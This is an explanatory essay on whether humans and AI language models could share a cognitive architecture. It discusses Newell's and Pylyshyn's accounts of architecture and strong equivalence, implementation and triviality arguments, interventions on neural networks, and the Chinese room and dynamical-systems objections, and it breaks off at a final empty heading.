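# Can Humans and AI Systems Share a Cognitive Architecture?

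## What a cognitive architecture is

A cognitive architecture is a theory of the fixed structure of a mind. It specifies which memories the mind has, what form their contents take, and which processes read and change them, but not what the mind knows or wants at a given moment. Researchers usually write it as a computer program so that they can compare its performance on a task with a person's. Psychologists and AI researchers developed the idea together, and some treat it as a single project. Rosenbloom, Lebiere and Laird, in *Cross-pollination among neuroscience, psychology and AI research yields a foundational understanding*, describe their work as pursuing general AI and an understanding of the human mind, each by way of the other. They acknowledge that a machine might reach general intelligence by a fundamentally different route.

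Whether people and AI systems could share a cognitive architecture involves three questions. The first is whether one framework can describe both kinds of system. The second is what "the same architecture" would have to mean for the claim to be testable, since a loose enough description treats a person and a thermostat as alike and a strict enough one separates identical twins. The third is whether a machine that shared the structure of the human mind would also share human values, meaning the things people pursue for their own sake and how they rank outcomes.

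### Structure and content

Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird (1989), in *Symbolic architectures for cognition*, begin with an ordinary digital computer. Its processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out and fetches the next one. This cycle is the same whether the computer is playing a game or keeping an inventory, but the program in memory differs. By analogy, they define the architecture of cognition as the "fixed system of mechanisms that underlies and produces cognitive behavior". The knowledge, skills and goals that the architecture stores and processes are its content. Langley, Laird and Rogers (2009), in *Cognitive architectures*, compare an architecture to a building, whose foundation, roof and rooms stay fixed while the occupants move the furniture. Because goals are part of the content, a description of the architecture does not specify which goals a system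 will have, and this bears on the question about values.

When a shopper adds £27 and £48 in her head, she uses the fact that seven and eight make fifteen and the method of carrying the one. Both are content, since she learned them at school and could have learned another method. Her architecture probably helps explain why she can keep only a few digits in mind at once and sometimes loses the carried one. Newell and colleagues count memory errors, slips of the tongue, perceptual illusions and limits of speed among the effects that reveal the architecture. If an architecture supported knowledge and goals perfectly, one could predict a person's behaviour from her knowledge, goals and situation without referring to the architecture. This complicates comparisons between people and machines, because when the shopper and a pocket calculator both reach £75, the answer reveals very little about how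 either is built. Failures reveal more, and so do regularities that persist whatever the task. Newell and colleagues' example is the power law of practice, by which the time a repeated task takes falls roughly as *T = aN*<sup>−*b*</sup>, where *N* is the number of attempts and *a* and *b* are constants for the task.

Lehman, Laird and Rosenbloom (1996), in *A Gentle Introduction to Soar, an Architecture for Human Cognition*, summarise the relation as behaviour = architecture × content. They use multiplication because an architecture with no content does nothing. They also point out that the distinction between architecture and content depends on the level of description. For example, a word processor is content for the computer that runs it, but architecture for a book chapter written in it.

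The comparison with a computer doesn't explain where a mind's content comes from, because a programmer installs a computer's programs but nobody installs arithmetic in a child. Taatgen and Anderson, in *The Past, Present, and Future of Cognitive Architectures*, list the source of this content among the large open questions for the approach, since modellers typically write the task knowledge in by hand. They also worry that the architecture would have little theoretical interest if minds were like computers, where almost all the intelligence is in the program. A theory of the human architecture therefore has to include the mechanisms that turn experience into content, and these have to run all the time. Newell and colleagues compare experience to water running into a bathtub, because it never stops and so leaves the mind no chance to process it later.

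### Where the idea came from

Taatgen and Anderson trace the term to computer science in the early 1960s, which had borrowed it from the design of buildings. Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, did the most to give it a role in psychology. In *You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win*, a commentary that later writers usually date to 1973, Newell (1972) complained that excellent experiments were not producing a cumulative understanding of the mind. He listed 59 phenomena that psychologists were studying and 24 either-or questions they hoped to settle, such as nature versus nurture and serial versus parallel processing. He doubted that another thirty years of this work would produce a science of the mind, because the either-or questions never seemed to get settled. For example, psychologists had written some hundreds of papers over 18 years on how people report items played to both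 ears at once, and the question was still open.

Newell's diagnosis was that people can do the same task by different methods. One shopper adds column by column while another rounds 48 up to 50 and takes off two, and an experimenter who averages their times gets a figure that describes neither. Newell argued that to work out which methods a person could use, one needs to know her goal, the task and the invariant structure of her processing. Psychologists mostly studied that structure a piece at a time and left out its control structure, the part that determines which operation comes next. He suggested building models complete enough to perform the task, studying one complex task such as chess from every side, or writing a single program that could do many different experimental tasks. Cognitive architectures grew mainly out of the last proposal.

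Newell and Herbert Simon also made a bolder claim about how any intelligent system must be structured. Newell and Simon (1975), in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, define a physical symbol system as a machine that holds physical patterns, called symbols, and combines them into expressions. It also has processes that create, modify, copy and destroy those expressions. Two properties distinguish it from a machine that only rearranges patterns. An expression can *designate* an object, which means the system can use the expression to affect the object or to behave in ways that depend on it. The system can also *interpret* an expression that designates a process, which means it can carry the process out. Their physical symbol system hypothesis is that such a system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". By "necessary" they mean that analysis will show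 any generally intelligent system to be a physical symbol system, and by "sufficient" that a large enough physical symbol system could be organised to show general intelligence. They had intelligence of human scope in mind, and they stressed that the hypothesis was empirical and could be false.

If the hypothesis is true, people and generally intelligent machines have something structural in common, though perhaps not much. Newell and Simon say their definition bears a strong family resemblance to every general-purpose computer, and they compare the hypothesis to the doctrine that living things consist of cells, which is true of both oaks and whales. Universal computing machines can all simulate one another, so flexibility alone cannot single out the human architecture. Newell and colleagues therefore drew up ten requirements that might narrow the field, including acting in real time, using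 vast amounts of knowledge, learning continuously, living in a social community and having a sense of self. *The Newell Test for a theory of cognition* (Anderson and Lebiere, 2004) later distilled Newell's lists into twelve criteria for judging such theories. Researchers were already disputing in 1989 whether an architecture has to be symbolic, and neural networks, which store what they learn as numbers, are the obvious test case.

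Newell made his fullest case in a 1990 book, *Unified Theories of Cognition*. In *Précis of Unified theories of cognition*, Newell (1992) wrote that psychology had a massive stock of reliable regularities and many "microtheories" that each explained a few of them. He wanted theories that covered the whole range from perception through thought to action. Lehman and colleagues compare the problem with microtheories to a jigsaw in which each discipline cuts its own pieces without checking that they fit anyone else's, although a single mind produces all the behaviour. Newell offered Soar, an architecture he had developed with Laird and Rosenbloom, as an example of a unified theory, and said explicitly that it was not the only candidate. John Anderson's ACT-R is the best-known alternative.

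### Levels of time and levels of description

The same book sorts human action into bands by how long it takes. The *biological band*, from about a tenth of a millisecond to ten milliseconds, covers the activity of neurons and small circuits. The *cognitive band*, from about a tenth of a second to ten seconds, covers recalling a fact or making a simple choice, and the shopper recalls that seven and eight make fifteen in around a second. The *rational band* covers minutes and hours of deliberate work towards a goal, such as the half hour she may spend on the household budget. The *social band* covers days, weeks and months, such as the months she took to learn arithmetic at school. *Spanning seven orders of magnitude* (2002) is named after the gap between laboratory effects of tens of milliseconds and educational results that take tens of hours, and it examines whether the slow learning breaks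 down into the fast events.

The architecture is easier to see in some bands than in others. Bowdoin College's *Unified Theories of Cognition*, a set of course notes on the book, reports Newell's argument that the longer the time span, the fewer the constraints on cognition. If the shopper has an hour, she can use paper, check her total or ask a friend, so her goals and knowledge explain most of what she does. With only a second, she has to rely on what her architecture supplies. Newell and colleagues therefore recommend studying responses too quick for a learned strategy to have much effect. By this reasoning, a language model that matches a person's delays and slips while budgeting passes a much stronger test of shared architecture than one that only produces the same budget.

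In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr separated three levels at which one can explain any system that processes information: what it computes and why, by what procedure, and in what material. To work out her bill, the shopper computes a sum, which is the right thing to compute because the amount she owes should not depend on the order in which the goods leave her basket. Her procedure is to picture the prices as decimal digits and add them from the right, carrying where needed. The material is her neurons. The shop's till computes the same sum, but it uses binary digits and a procedure suited to them, and its material is silicon. Her friend who rounds to 50 computes the same sum in the same kind of material as she does, but by a different procedure. A cognitive architecture belongs mainly to the level of procedure. It specifies the memories and basic operations from which a mind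 can build its methods, while the mind's content determines which method it uses.

### How a language model works

The AI systems that people most often compare with themselves are large language models. Nearly all are transformers, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, turns each token into a long list of numbers, and passes these lists through a series of layers, often dozens. In each layer, a mechanism called attention brings in information from earlier tokens, in proportions that the network computes anew for each text, and a further step transforms the result. The last layer produces a probability for every token that could come next. The system picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

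The layers' behavior depends on their weights, billions of adjustable numbers that start out random. In training, the network predicts the next token across enormous quantities of text, and after each batch an algorithm shifts the weights slightly so that the network gives the actual next tokens a higher probability. A well-trained network that receives "27 + 48 =" gives "75" a high probability, though nobody programmed a rule for addition into it. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on chosen examples, or on scores for its answers, until it follows instructions and holds a conversation.

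Engineers use "architecture" to mean a model's *network design*, the number of layers and how they connect, which is set before training. Training then produces a *learned organisation* that no engineer designed, in which some parts of the network might come to handle arithmetic and others grammar. Many products wrap the model in an *agent system*, which adds a memory, tools such as a calculator, and a control loop that calls the model repeatedly until a task is done.

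Any of the three could be compared with the human architecture, for the reason the word processor example showed. For the network design, the weights are content, since developers can train the same design on French novels or on chess games. For a conversation, the trained network is fixed and the text it is given is content. For a week-long task, the control loop is fixed, and the content includes the notes the agent has saved. The weights are hard to classify because the same numbers hold both facts about the world and any general machinery for using those facts, and researchers have to find out by experiment which is which.

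The choice also affects how well a language model meets Newell and colleagues' requirement of continuous learning. Most models' weights do not change in ordinary use, so whatever a model picks up in a conversation lasts only as long as the text does. An agent system that saves notes and reads them back the next day meets at least part of the requirement, even though its network has not changed.

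## What it would mean for two systems to share an architecture

Suppose a shopper adds up prices in her head, carrying the one, and gets £75. A pocket calculator gives the same total but has little else in common with her. Her friend who rounds up has the same kinds of memory and basic mental steps available, but combines the steps differently. A stranger who carries the one shares those resources and also follows the shopper's procedure. Someone who says that a person and an AI system share an architecture could mean any of these similarities, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

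### Four grades of sameness

| What the two systems share | What follows if they do | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Input-output behaviour (weak equivalence) | Either could replace the other on the task | Answers to a wide range of problems |
| Organisation of parts, at a stated grain | Damage to corresponding parts harms corresponding abilities | Brain injury, ablation, tasks that interfere with each other |
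| Procedure and basic operations (strong equivalence) | The same problems are harder for both, and for the same reasons | Relative timings, slips, intermediate steps |
| Physical mechanism | Both respond alike even to heat, drugs or a power cut | Anatomy, chemistry, circuit diagrams |

The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn built his account of the mind around strong equivalence. Pylyshyn (1984), in *Constraining Functional Architecture*, argues that nobody can describe a mental procedure neutrally, because every procedure presupposes some set of basic operations. A machine that can retrieve an item by name can "fetch the price of milk" in one step, while a machine that has to read along a tape needs a long search. For Pylyshyn, an operation is basic only if the mind carries it out without intermediate thoughts. If a shopper can report a half-finished total, then adding two prices is not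 basic for her, and a model that treats it as a single step omits her intermediate thoughts.

These grades do not form a simple scale. A shared architecture does not guarantee the same behaviour, since two people with the same architecture can give different answers because only one of them knows French. They would behave alike if they had the same content. Strong equivalence is a relation between two ways of doing a particular task. The shopper and her friend are not strongly equivalent on this sum, yet either could have learned the other's method. Two systems share an architecture when they have the same parts and basic operations, and strong equivalence across many tasks is evidence that they do.

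### Two ways to add

Timings can distinguish procedures that give identical answers. One adder might look up every sum in a memorised table and always take 900 milliseconds (ms). A second might count up from the larger number, taking 600 ms to start plus 400 ms for each step. A third might count up at the same speed, but always from the first number.

| Problem | Looks up the answer | Counts on from the larger number | Counts on from the first number |
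|---|---|---|---|
| 9 + 2 | 900 ms | 1,400 ms | 1,400 ms |
| 2 + 9 | 900 ms | 1,400 ms | 4,200 ms |
| 9 + 8 | 900 ms | 3,800 ms | 3,800 ms |

A record of their answers would not distinguish the three. Neither would their times on a single problem, since the two counters can be told apart on 2 + 9 but not on 9 + 2. The relevant evidence is how the time changes from problem to problem. A chip that counted on from the larger number a thousand times faster would take 1.4 ms for 9 + 2 and 3.8 ms for 9 + 8, but its times would still follow the same pattern as the slower counter's. Pylyshyn calls two procedures complexity-equivalent when the resources they use, such as time or memory, vary in the same way with the input. He treats this as necessary but not sufficient for strong equivalence.

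Psychologists have made this comparison in practice. *Some counting models for first grade performance data on simple addition facts* uses response times because the children made too few mistakes to analyze, with only one or two of thirty answering wrongly on most problems. In a 1972 experiment, Groen and Parkman gave first graders sums no larger than 5 + 4 and had them press a button for the answer. According to *On the problem-size effect in small additions* (Barrouillet and Thevenot, 2013), the smaller of the two numbers best predicted the children's times, and each extra unit added about 410 ms, as one would expect if the children counted on from the larger number. Sums such as 3 + 3 were an exception. The children answered them quickly, with no apparent effect of size, so Groen and Parkman suggested that the children remembered the answers.

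In adults the slope was only 20 ms per unit, which seemed too fast for counting. Groen and Parkman proposed that adults remember the answer and fall back on counting in about 5% of cases, and 5% of 410 ms is about 20 ms. Later researchers mostly agreed that adults remember the answer, but explained the slope by weaker or more confusable memories for larger sums. Barrouillet and Thevenot reopened the question with 91 students who added numbers from 1 to 4. The students' times rose steadily with both numbers, from 673 ms for 2 + 1 to 709 ms for 4 + 1, and Barrouillet and Thevenot argue that a very fast, compacted form of counting fits this pattern better than remembering does. Timings can rule out many procedures and still leave several possible, and after four decades of measurement psychologists still disagree about how adults add 2 and 1.

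Pylyshyn gives two reasons for caution about using timing as a measure. On some computers, a program can run slowly for reasons unrelated to the program, such as a mechanical arm having to travel further across a disk. People asked to imagine scanning a scene may also deliberately take as long as they believe a real scan would take. He therefore proposes a further test, which he calls cognitive impenetrability. To pass it, a basic operation must work the same way whatever the person believes or wants, although illness, growing up or long practice may change it. Beliefs and goals can still change which operations the person uses. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* argues that researchers can choose among rival models of mental procedure only if they also study the brain processes that carry out those procedures.

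### The mapping condition

One can state exactly what it means for a physical system to have a given abstract structure. The condition is

*h*(*f*(*x*)) = *g*(*h*(*x*)).

Suppose an electronic device adds by counting up from one of the numbers. Here *x* is the device's complete electrical state at some moment, and *f* is its transition rule, so *f*(*x*) is its next state. The architecture is an abstract counter whose states are pairs of numbers, the running total and the number of steps left. Its transition rule, *g*, adds one to the total and subtracts one from the steps, so (9, 2) becomes (10, 1). The map *h* translates each electrical state into the pair it represents. If *h*(*x*) is (9, 2), the condition requires *h*(*f*(*x*)) to be (10, 1). In general, letting the circuit run and then translating must give the same result as translating first and then applying the counter's rule.

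For a person and a machine to share this architecture, there must be a map from the person's brain states and a map from the machine's states that both satisfy the condition with the same *g*. The brain and the machine need not resemble each other in any other way.

Wolpert and Korbel (2025), in *What does it mean for a system to compute?*, give a general version in which many physical states can stand for one abstract state, so a device can warm up a little without losing count. *Computational Dynamical Systems* (2024) also allows for a slowdown, in which one step of the abstract machine can take several physical steps, and the number can vary. Allowing this discards the timing differences that distinguished the adders. Anyone who claims strong equivalence therefore has to limit the slowdown, for instance by requiring each basic operation to take roughly the same time whenever it occurs.

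The condition is also easy to satisfy if the architecture is crude enough. An architecture with a single state that always leads back to itself fits every object, because we can map all of an object's states to that one. This is the extreme case of the thermostat problem, and it is why anyone who claims that two systems share an architecture needs to specify the level of detail at which they share it.

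### Rocks, clocks and untrained networks

Some philosophers think the condition is too easy to satisfy, even for a detailed architecture. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary physical object implements every finite-state automaton, an abstract machine with a fixed list of states and a rule for moving between them. John Searle made a similar point in 1990, suggesting that the molecules in his wall must somewhere move in a pattern that matches a word-processing program. If they are right, a person and a language model share an architecture only in the sense that any ordinary physical object, such as a wall, shares it too.

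Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out Putnam's argument in detail. Radiation and gravity keep disturbing a rock, so its exact physical state never repeats. Putnam takes the seven minutes from 12:00 to 12:07 and labels the rock's states in alternate minutes A and B. Under these labels, the rock goes through the sequence ABABABA, as would an automaton that alternates between two states. In the same way, one could label the rock's state at noon "9, two to go", its state a minute later "10, one to go" and the next "11, finished", and claim that the rock had added 9 and 2.

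Chalmers replies that the labels describe only what the rock actually did. A real adder would have reached 17 if the problem had been 9 + 8, and it would still have reached 11 if a cloud had passed over. Nothing guarantees that the labelled rock would have done either. The mapping condition must therefore hold for every input and every state of the architecture, including states that never came up. With inputs included, the condition becomes *h*(*f*(*x*, *i*)) = *g*(*h*(*x*), *k*(*i*)), where *i* is a physical input such as a key press and *k* translates it into the number it stands for.

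Chalmers then finds ways round his own reply. He shows that any object containing a clock and a dial implements every automaton that takes no input. The clock passes through its states reliably whatever the external conditions, and a dial with enough settings provides extra states to represent those the automaton did not reach. This construction fails for automata that take input, because a clock does not respond to input. But a system that has a dial and records all its inputs implements every automaton with the same input-output behaviour as its own. Suppose one machine prints zero whatever number it receives, and another tests whether the number is prime and then prints zero regardless. With a dial and a recorder added, the first machine implements the second by this definition. Strong equivalence would then amount to little more than weak equivalence.

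Chalmers avoids this problem by requiring the states to have parts. In what he calls a combinatorial state automaton, each part of the abstract state corresponds to a separate region of the physical system, and every combination of the parts' values must lead to the correct next state. In the counting device, the running total and the number of steps left must be stored in different places. One could then change the steps left from two to eight without changing the total, and the device would arrive at 17. Few objects meet this requirement when the set of parts is complex. The requirement suits cognitive architectures well because they are theories of which parts a mind has and how those parts affect one another.

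Not everyone accepts that unrealised possibilities matter. In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) relies on the weaker result that, over a finite time, any open physical system implements the trace of an automaton, meaning the states the automaton passes through on one run. This may be a problem for theories of consciousness, since it is strange to think that a present experience depends on circuits that happen to be idle. It is much less of a problem for theories of architecture. An architecture stays fixed while content changes, so a theory of it is mostly about what a system would do with other content.

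The dispute has returned in research on neural networks. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) offers an account of implementation based on causal abstraction, which requires interventions on the abstract machine to match interventions on the physical one. Researchers can intervene on a network directly. For example, they can run it on 9 + 8, copy the activity thought to represent the smaller number, and paste it into a run on 9 + 2. If they have identified the right activity, the network should answer 17.

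In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network passes this test for any algorithm if the map can be arbitrarily complicated. They also demonstrate the problem on language models with random weights. The task was to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", where the answer is Mary. With a sufficiently flexible map, the untrained models matched the proposed algorithm in 100% of the interventions.

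In such cases the computation happens in the map, because whoever labelled the rock's states already had to know that 9 and 2 make 11. Wolpert and Korbel observe that researchers nearly always assume, without saying so, that the map must not do any serious computation, and they suggest enforcing this by limiting how much computation the map requires. Many researchers on neural networks allow only linear maps, which amount to weighted sums of the network's activity. Sutter and colleagues accept that this stops matches from being trivial, but there is good evidence that networks encode some information in more complicated ways, and they see no principled way to decide which maps to allow. A reasonable precaution is to choose the permitted maps before the test and check that an untrained network fails with them. Sutter and colleagues' results suggest that this can work, because the map needed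 for a perfect match became simpler as training went on.

### Having a structure and imitating one

Universal computers can simulate one another, which poses a different problem. A laptop can run Soar, and a person with a pencil and enough patience can carry out any program by hand. Pylyshyn notes that she could even reproduce another architecture's timings by pausing for the right interval after each step. If being able to simulate an architecture were enough to share it, all universal machines would share all architectures.

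Two systems share an architecture only if both actually have the same structure at the level in question. A laptop running Soar contains a system with Soar's structure, because the states of the running program follow Soar's rules for every input. Once the user closes the program, the laptop has only the capacity for that structure. A language model told to add like a six-year-old may write "nine, ten, eleven", but this counting is in the text and disappears if the model is told to answer immediately, so it belongs to the model's content and not to its architecture. Whether a program with the right structure would also understand anything, which Searle denies in his Chinese room argument, is a separate question.

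When one architecture imitates another, the number of steps or the time it takes often reveals the imitation. Pylyshyn describes a method for finding an item in a table that takes about the same number of steps however long the table is, as long as the machine can fetch items by name. On a machine that stores everything along a tape, an emulation of this method returns the same items, but the number of steps grows with the square of the number stored. In people, he thinks that regularities of about 20 to 100 ms per operation probably reflect the native architecture, since that leaves hardly any time to imitate another one. He admits that this is an assumption that has to prove useful.

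### Different materials and the question of grain

The idea that silicon and neurons could support the same architecture rests on multiple realisability, the thesis that physically different states can be the same mental state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* illustrates it with pain, which might be a brain state in a mammal, an electronic state in a suitably programmed computer and a state of green slime in an alien. Putnam used the thesis in the 1960s against philosophers who identified mental states with brain states. Jerry Fodor extended it to other sciences in 1974, pointing out that economic laws cover coins, banknotes and cheques even though these share no interesting physical property. If Putnam and Fodor are right, two systems can be strongly equivalent without sharing a physical mechanism.

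Bechtel and Mundale (1997), in *Multiple Realizability Revisited*, suspect that the usual examples of multiple realizability depend on describing mental states coarsely, so that they look the same, and brains finely, so that they look different. Putnam compared hunger in people and octopuses, which is the same state if it is described coarsely, as whatever makes an animal look for food. But their brains also have a good deal in common when described that coarsely, and their hunger differs when described as finely as their brains, because people and octopuses want different foods and get them differently. Bechtel and Mundale add that neuroscientists routinely match brain areas across species. Korbinian Brodmann, whose 1909 map of the cortex is still in use, drew on 55 species and gave corresponding areas the same numbers.

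Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro similarly argue in *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016) that a case counts as multiple realisation only if the systems differ in a way that affects how they do the job. A steel corkscrew and an aluminium one of the same design don't qualify, because they pull a cork in the same way. Anyone who thinks that people and machines could share an architecture can accept this standard. A silicon adder and a child who both count on from the larger number would be, in the relevant respect, two examples of one mechanism, and so would share an architecture in the intended sense.

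*Testing Multiple Readability*, a reply to Bechtel and Mundale, objects that the matching brain areas they cite in related species are similar because the species inherited them from a common ancestor. It argues that the relevant cases are similar traits that evolved separately. A blog post, *What is "the grain problem"?*, questions the metaphor of grain. It is easy to list vision, colour vision and three-colour vision in order of increasing detail, but much harder to say what the matching biological steps would be. Bechtel and Mundale limit their conclusion to "organic life forms", which leaves the case of computers open. A language model shares no ancestor with us, so it is a better test than a monkey, although it may have picked up human methods by learning from human writing.

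I think their practical advice to describe both systems at the same level of detail still holds despite these objections. At a coarse level, a language model's context window (the text it can take into account at once) and a person's working memory are both short-term stores. At a finer level, a context window may hold hundreds of thousands of tokens word for word, while a person forgets a phone number within seconds of ceasing to rehearse it. Both descriptions are accurate, but a researcher who uses the coarse one to show that the two are alike cannot then use it to predict human forgetting.

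### Which part of an AI system to compare

The human cognitive architecture could be compared with an AI system's network design, with the trained model, or with the design and training algorithm together, and a claim that is true of one may be false of the others. The network design is the same in a trained model and in a copy whose weights are still random, so whatever follows from the design alone is also true of a network that produces gibberish. The design can still be a candidate, since a human architecture without content does nothing either. The larger difficulty is that the human architecture has its own learning mechanisms, whereas a language model depends on an outside training algorithm. The closer counterpart to the human architecture may therefore be the design and the training algorithm together.

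If the question is how a competent system does a task, the learned organisation is the natural candidate, but it is also the hardest to identify. Wolpert and Korbel distinguish computers that people construct, whose designers choose what each physical state stands for, from systems such as brains, where scientists have to infer it. A trained network is partly like each. Engineers chose which voltages stand for which numbers, but nobody chose how those numbers would represent the fact that seven and eight make fifteen. To infer that, researchers need the interventions and restricted maps described above.

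An agent system is much easier to interpret, because programmers wrote its control loop and labelled its memory. This also makes it easy to draw a diagram of the agent whose boxes match those of a cognitive architecture. Pylyshyn quotes a warning from Newell and Simon that a model may be accurate but superficial if the essential problem solving happens inside one of its operators. In many agents, a single call to a language model decides what to do next, so the diagram can match without showing how most of the thinking is done. Someone who compares agents with people at this level needs to explain what happens inside the call or limit the claim to the outer loop.

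### What a substantive claim has to specify

Someone might claim that a certain language model adds by counting on, as Groen and Parkman's first graders seemed to. That claim specifies a level, because it is about procedure and not just answers or materials, and a grain of one operation per unit counted. It doesn't yet specify a candidate, because the model might count in its written working, which would be a fact about the text it produces, or inside the trained network before it writes anything, which would be a fact about the network's learned organisation.

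The choice of candidate determines which predictions could fail. If the model counts in writing, 9 + 8 should take more tokens than 9 + 2. If it counts internally, response time can't test the claim, because a standard transformer puts every token through the same number of layers and takes about as long on an easy sum as on a hard one. Researchers would have to find some other measure that increases with the smaller number, such as the error rate or the depth of the layer at which the answer first becomes detectable. They would also have to say beforehand what pattern would count against the claim. A measure that stays flat as the smaller number increases, as it does for the adder with the memorised table, should count against it.

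Interventions provide a stricter test. Suppose researchers find activity in the network that seems to hold the running total. Disrupting it partway through should cause more errors on 9 + 8 than on 9 + 2, since a longer count leaves more chances for the total to go wrong. Asking a child to repeat a nonsense syllable while she adds should have a similar effect, if she keeps the count in her head as inner speech. Replacing the network's total with a different one should also shift its answer by the difference, just as whispering a wrong number to the child might throw off her count. The cognitive scientists Paul Bello and Selmer Bringsjord also want formal proofs of equivalence. Even without a proof, a match in both the processing each problem requires and the effects of interference would be hard to explain if the child and the network were adding in different ways.

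## Objections to treating thought as computation

Looking for strong equivalence between a person and a machine only makes sense if people think by carrying out procedures built from basic operations. Some philosophers and cognitive scientists deny that they do. Others accept that they do but deny that a machine with the same procedures would be thinking. Judging these objections requires separating two claims that the phrase "the mind is a computer" can express. The first is that researchers can model human cognition computationally, as meteorologists model the weather. The second is that human cognition *is* computation, so a machine running the right program would have a mind rather than just simulate one.

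*Author's Reply to Corey Maley*, whose author also wrote *The Idealized Mind* (2025), defends computational models as a legitimate way to study the brain but doubts that neural systems literally compute. These two positions are consistent. How much the distinction matters depends on what is being modelled. *contra anil seth on ai consciousness*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, points out that a simulated hurricane gets nobody wet but a simulated calculator does add. Getting wet requires water, whereas adding only requires states that change in the right pattern. The dispute is therefore about whether thinking is more like raining or more like adding, and the answer may differ from one part of the mind to another.

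A person and a machine could have the same abstract structure, and so share an architecture, even if it were wrong to call what the person does computing. For example, a good weather program roughly satisfies the mapping condition, because translating today's atmosphere into numbers and running the program gives about the same result as waiting a day and translating the atmosphere then. This match doesn't require the atmosphere itself to be computing.

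### The Chinese room

The best-known objection to the second claim comes from Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). Searle was responding to programs by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about simple stories. Given a story in which a man is served a burnt hamburger and storms out without paying, such a program could answer that he hadn't eaten it, although the story doesn't mention this. Some researchers concluded that the program understood the story.

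Searle argues that running a program is not enough for understanding. He imagines that he is locked in a room with a batch of Chinese writing, though he knows no Chinese. He then receives a second batch, along with rules in English for matching its characters to those in the first by shape. A third batch comes with more rules, which specify which characters to pass out in response. The people outside call the second batch a story, the third batch questions, the characters he passes out answers, and the rules the program. Eventually his answers are as good as a native speaker's. He has done everything a computer does when it runs the program, but he still understands no Chinese.

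According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, Searle rejects "strong AI", the view that a suitably programmed computer literally understands, but does not object to "weak AI", which uses computers to simulate thought. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes his wider target as functionalism, the view that what makes something a mental state is its causal role, not the material that plays it.

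The systems reply is that the man is only one component, like a computer's processor, and that the whole system of man, rulebook and paper understands Chinese. Searle answers by having the man memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. The man then contains the whole system, Searle argues, but still understands no Chinese. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Searle also thinks the reply would imply that minds are everywhere, since even a stomach could be described as processing information. This second point is related to the triviality arguments, and the requirement that separate parts respond correctly to every input answers most of it.

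Searle's first answer doesn't rule out the possibility that a man who had memorised the rules might contain a second system that understood Chinese even though he didn't, just as a laptop running Soar contains a system built quite differently from its processor. Searle finds this ridiculous, but it is hard to know how far to trust anyone's intuition about a man who has memorised what might be billions of rules.

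Defenders of the robot reply accept that manipulating symbols isn't enough for understanding, and propose connecting the symbols to the world. If the computer sat inside a robot with cameras and limbs, its symbol for "hamburger" would have causal links to hamburgers. Searle points out that they have conceded that a program alone isn't enough. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives now come from a camera, and some of those he passes out move the robot's arms, but he doesn't know this and his work hasn't changed. Again, his ignorance settles whether the robot understands only if he is the right place to look for understanding.

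Searle argues that even a program that simulated every neuron of a Chinese speaker would not understand Chinese. He illustrates this with a man who opens and closes valves in a network of water pipes laid out like that speaker's brain. He thinks that understanding depends on the brain's biochemistry, as photosynthesis depends on a leaf's. If he is right, no evidence of strong equivalence, however detailed, could show that a machine understands anything.

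### The steam-engine governor

Tim van Gelder's 1995 paper *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* raises a different doubt, about whether thinking proceeds by steps at all. His example is a steam engine that must run at a constant speed while the steam pressure and the workload vary. An engineer might solve the problem with a program that measures the speed, compares it with the target, calculates how far to adjust the throttle valve, adjusts it and starts again. James Watt's governor does the job without any of these steps. The engine turns a vertical spindle with two hinged arms, each carrying a metal ball. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and upwards, and a linkage closes the valve.

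Van Gelder describes the arms with a differential equation:

*d*²*θ*/*dt*² = (*nω*)² cos *θ* sin *θ* − (*g*/*l*) sin *θ* − *r* *dθ*/*dt*.

Here *θ* is the angle of the arms from the vertical, *ω* is the engine's speed and *n* is the gearing between engine and spindle. The other constants are gravity (*g*), arm length (*l*) and hinge friction (*r*). On the right, the first term drives the arms outwards, the second pulls them down and the third damps their movement. If the engine ran at a steady speed high enough to lift the arms, they would settle where cos *θ* = *g*/(*l*(*nω*)²), so a faster engine means higher arms. But the arms also control the valve, which changes the engine's speed. Arm angle and engine speed therefore affect each other continuously, and the governor has no separate steps of measuring and then calculating.

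Van Gelder argues that the arm angle isn't a representation of the speed for another process to use, and that there is no computation without representations. He suggests that cognition may work the same way. One of his examples is a model of motivation in which hunger drives eating and eating reduces hunger, so the desire for food rises and falls continuously. *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* quotes his claim with Robert Port that "dynamical and computational systems are fundamentally different kinds of systems". They also hold that the cognitive system is the nervous system, body and environment together.

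A laptop can easily simulate the governor, so none of this counts against the modelling claim. Van Gelder objects to the second claim, and to models that divide thinking into separate steps and stores.

The usual reply is that a system can be both dynamical and computational. Isaac, in *Embodied Cognition as Analog Computation*, thinks that opponents of computation have relied too heavily on intuitions about simple devices such as the governor. His preferred example is the MONIAC, a machine built in 1949 that modelled the British economy with water flowing between tanks. Its water levels changed continuously and affected one another, as the governor's arms and engine do. But the levels also stood for quantities such as savings, and economists used the machine to work out the effects of a policy. Digital computers are also both dynamical and computational. Differential equations describe the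 voltages in a chip, and mapping those voltages to numbers shows that the chip is adding. Arguably, even the governor's arm angle stands for the engine's speed, since the linkage uses it to set the valve.

The reply shows that the two descriptions are compatible, but not that both are true of people. A chip's voltages can be mapped to a step-by-step procedure because engineers designed them to settle between steps. Whether brain activity also settles into distinct steps, at around the tenth of a second where the cognitive band begins, is an empirical question. The first graders' times rose steadily with the smaller number, which is some evidence that it does during mental arithmetic. Reaching for a cup may well be more like the governor, which adjusts continuously.

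### Living bodies

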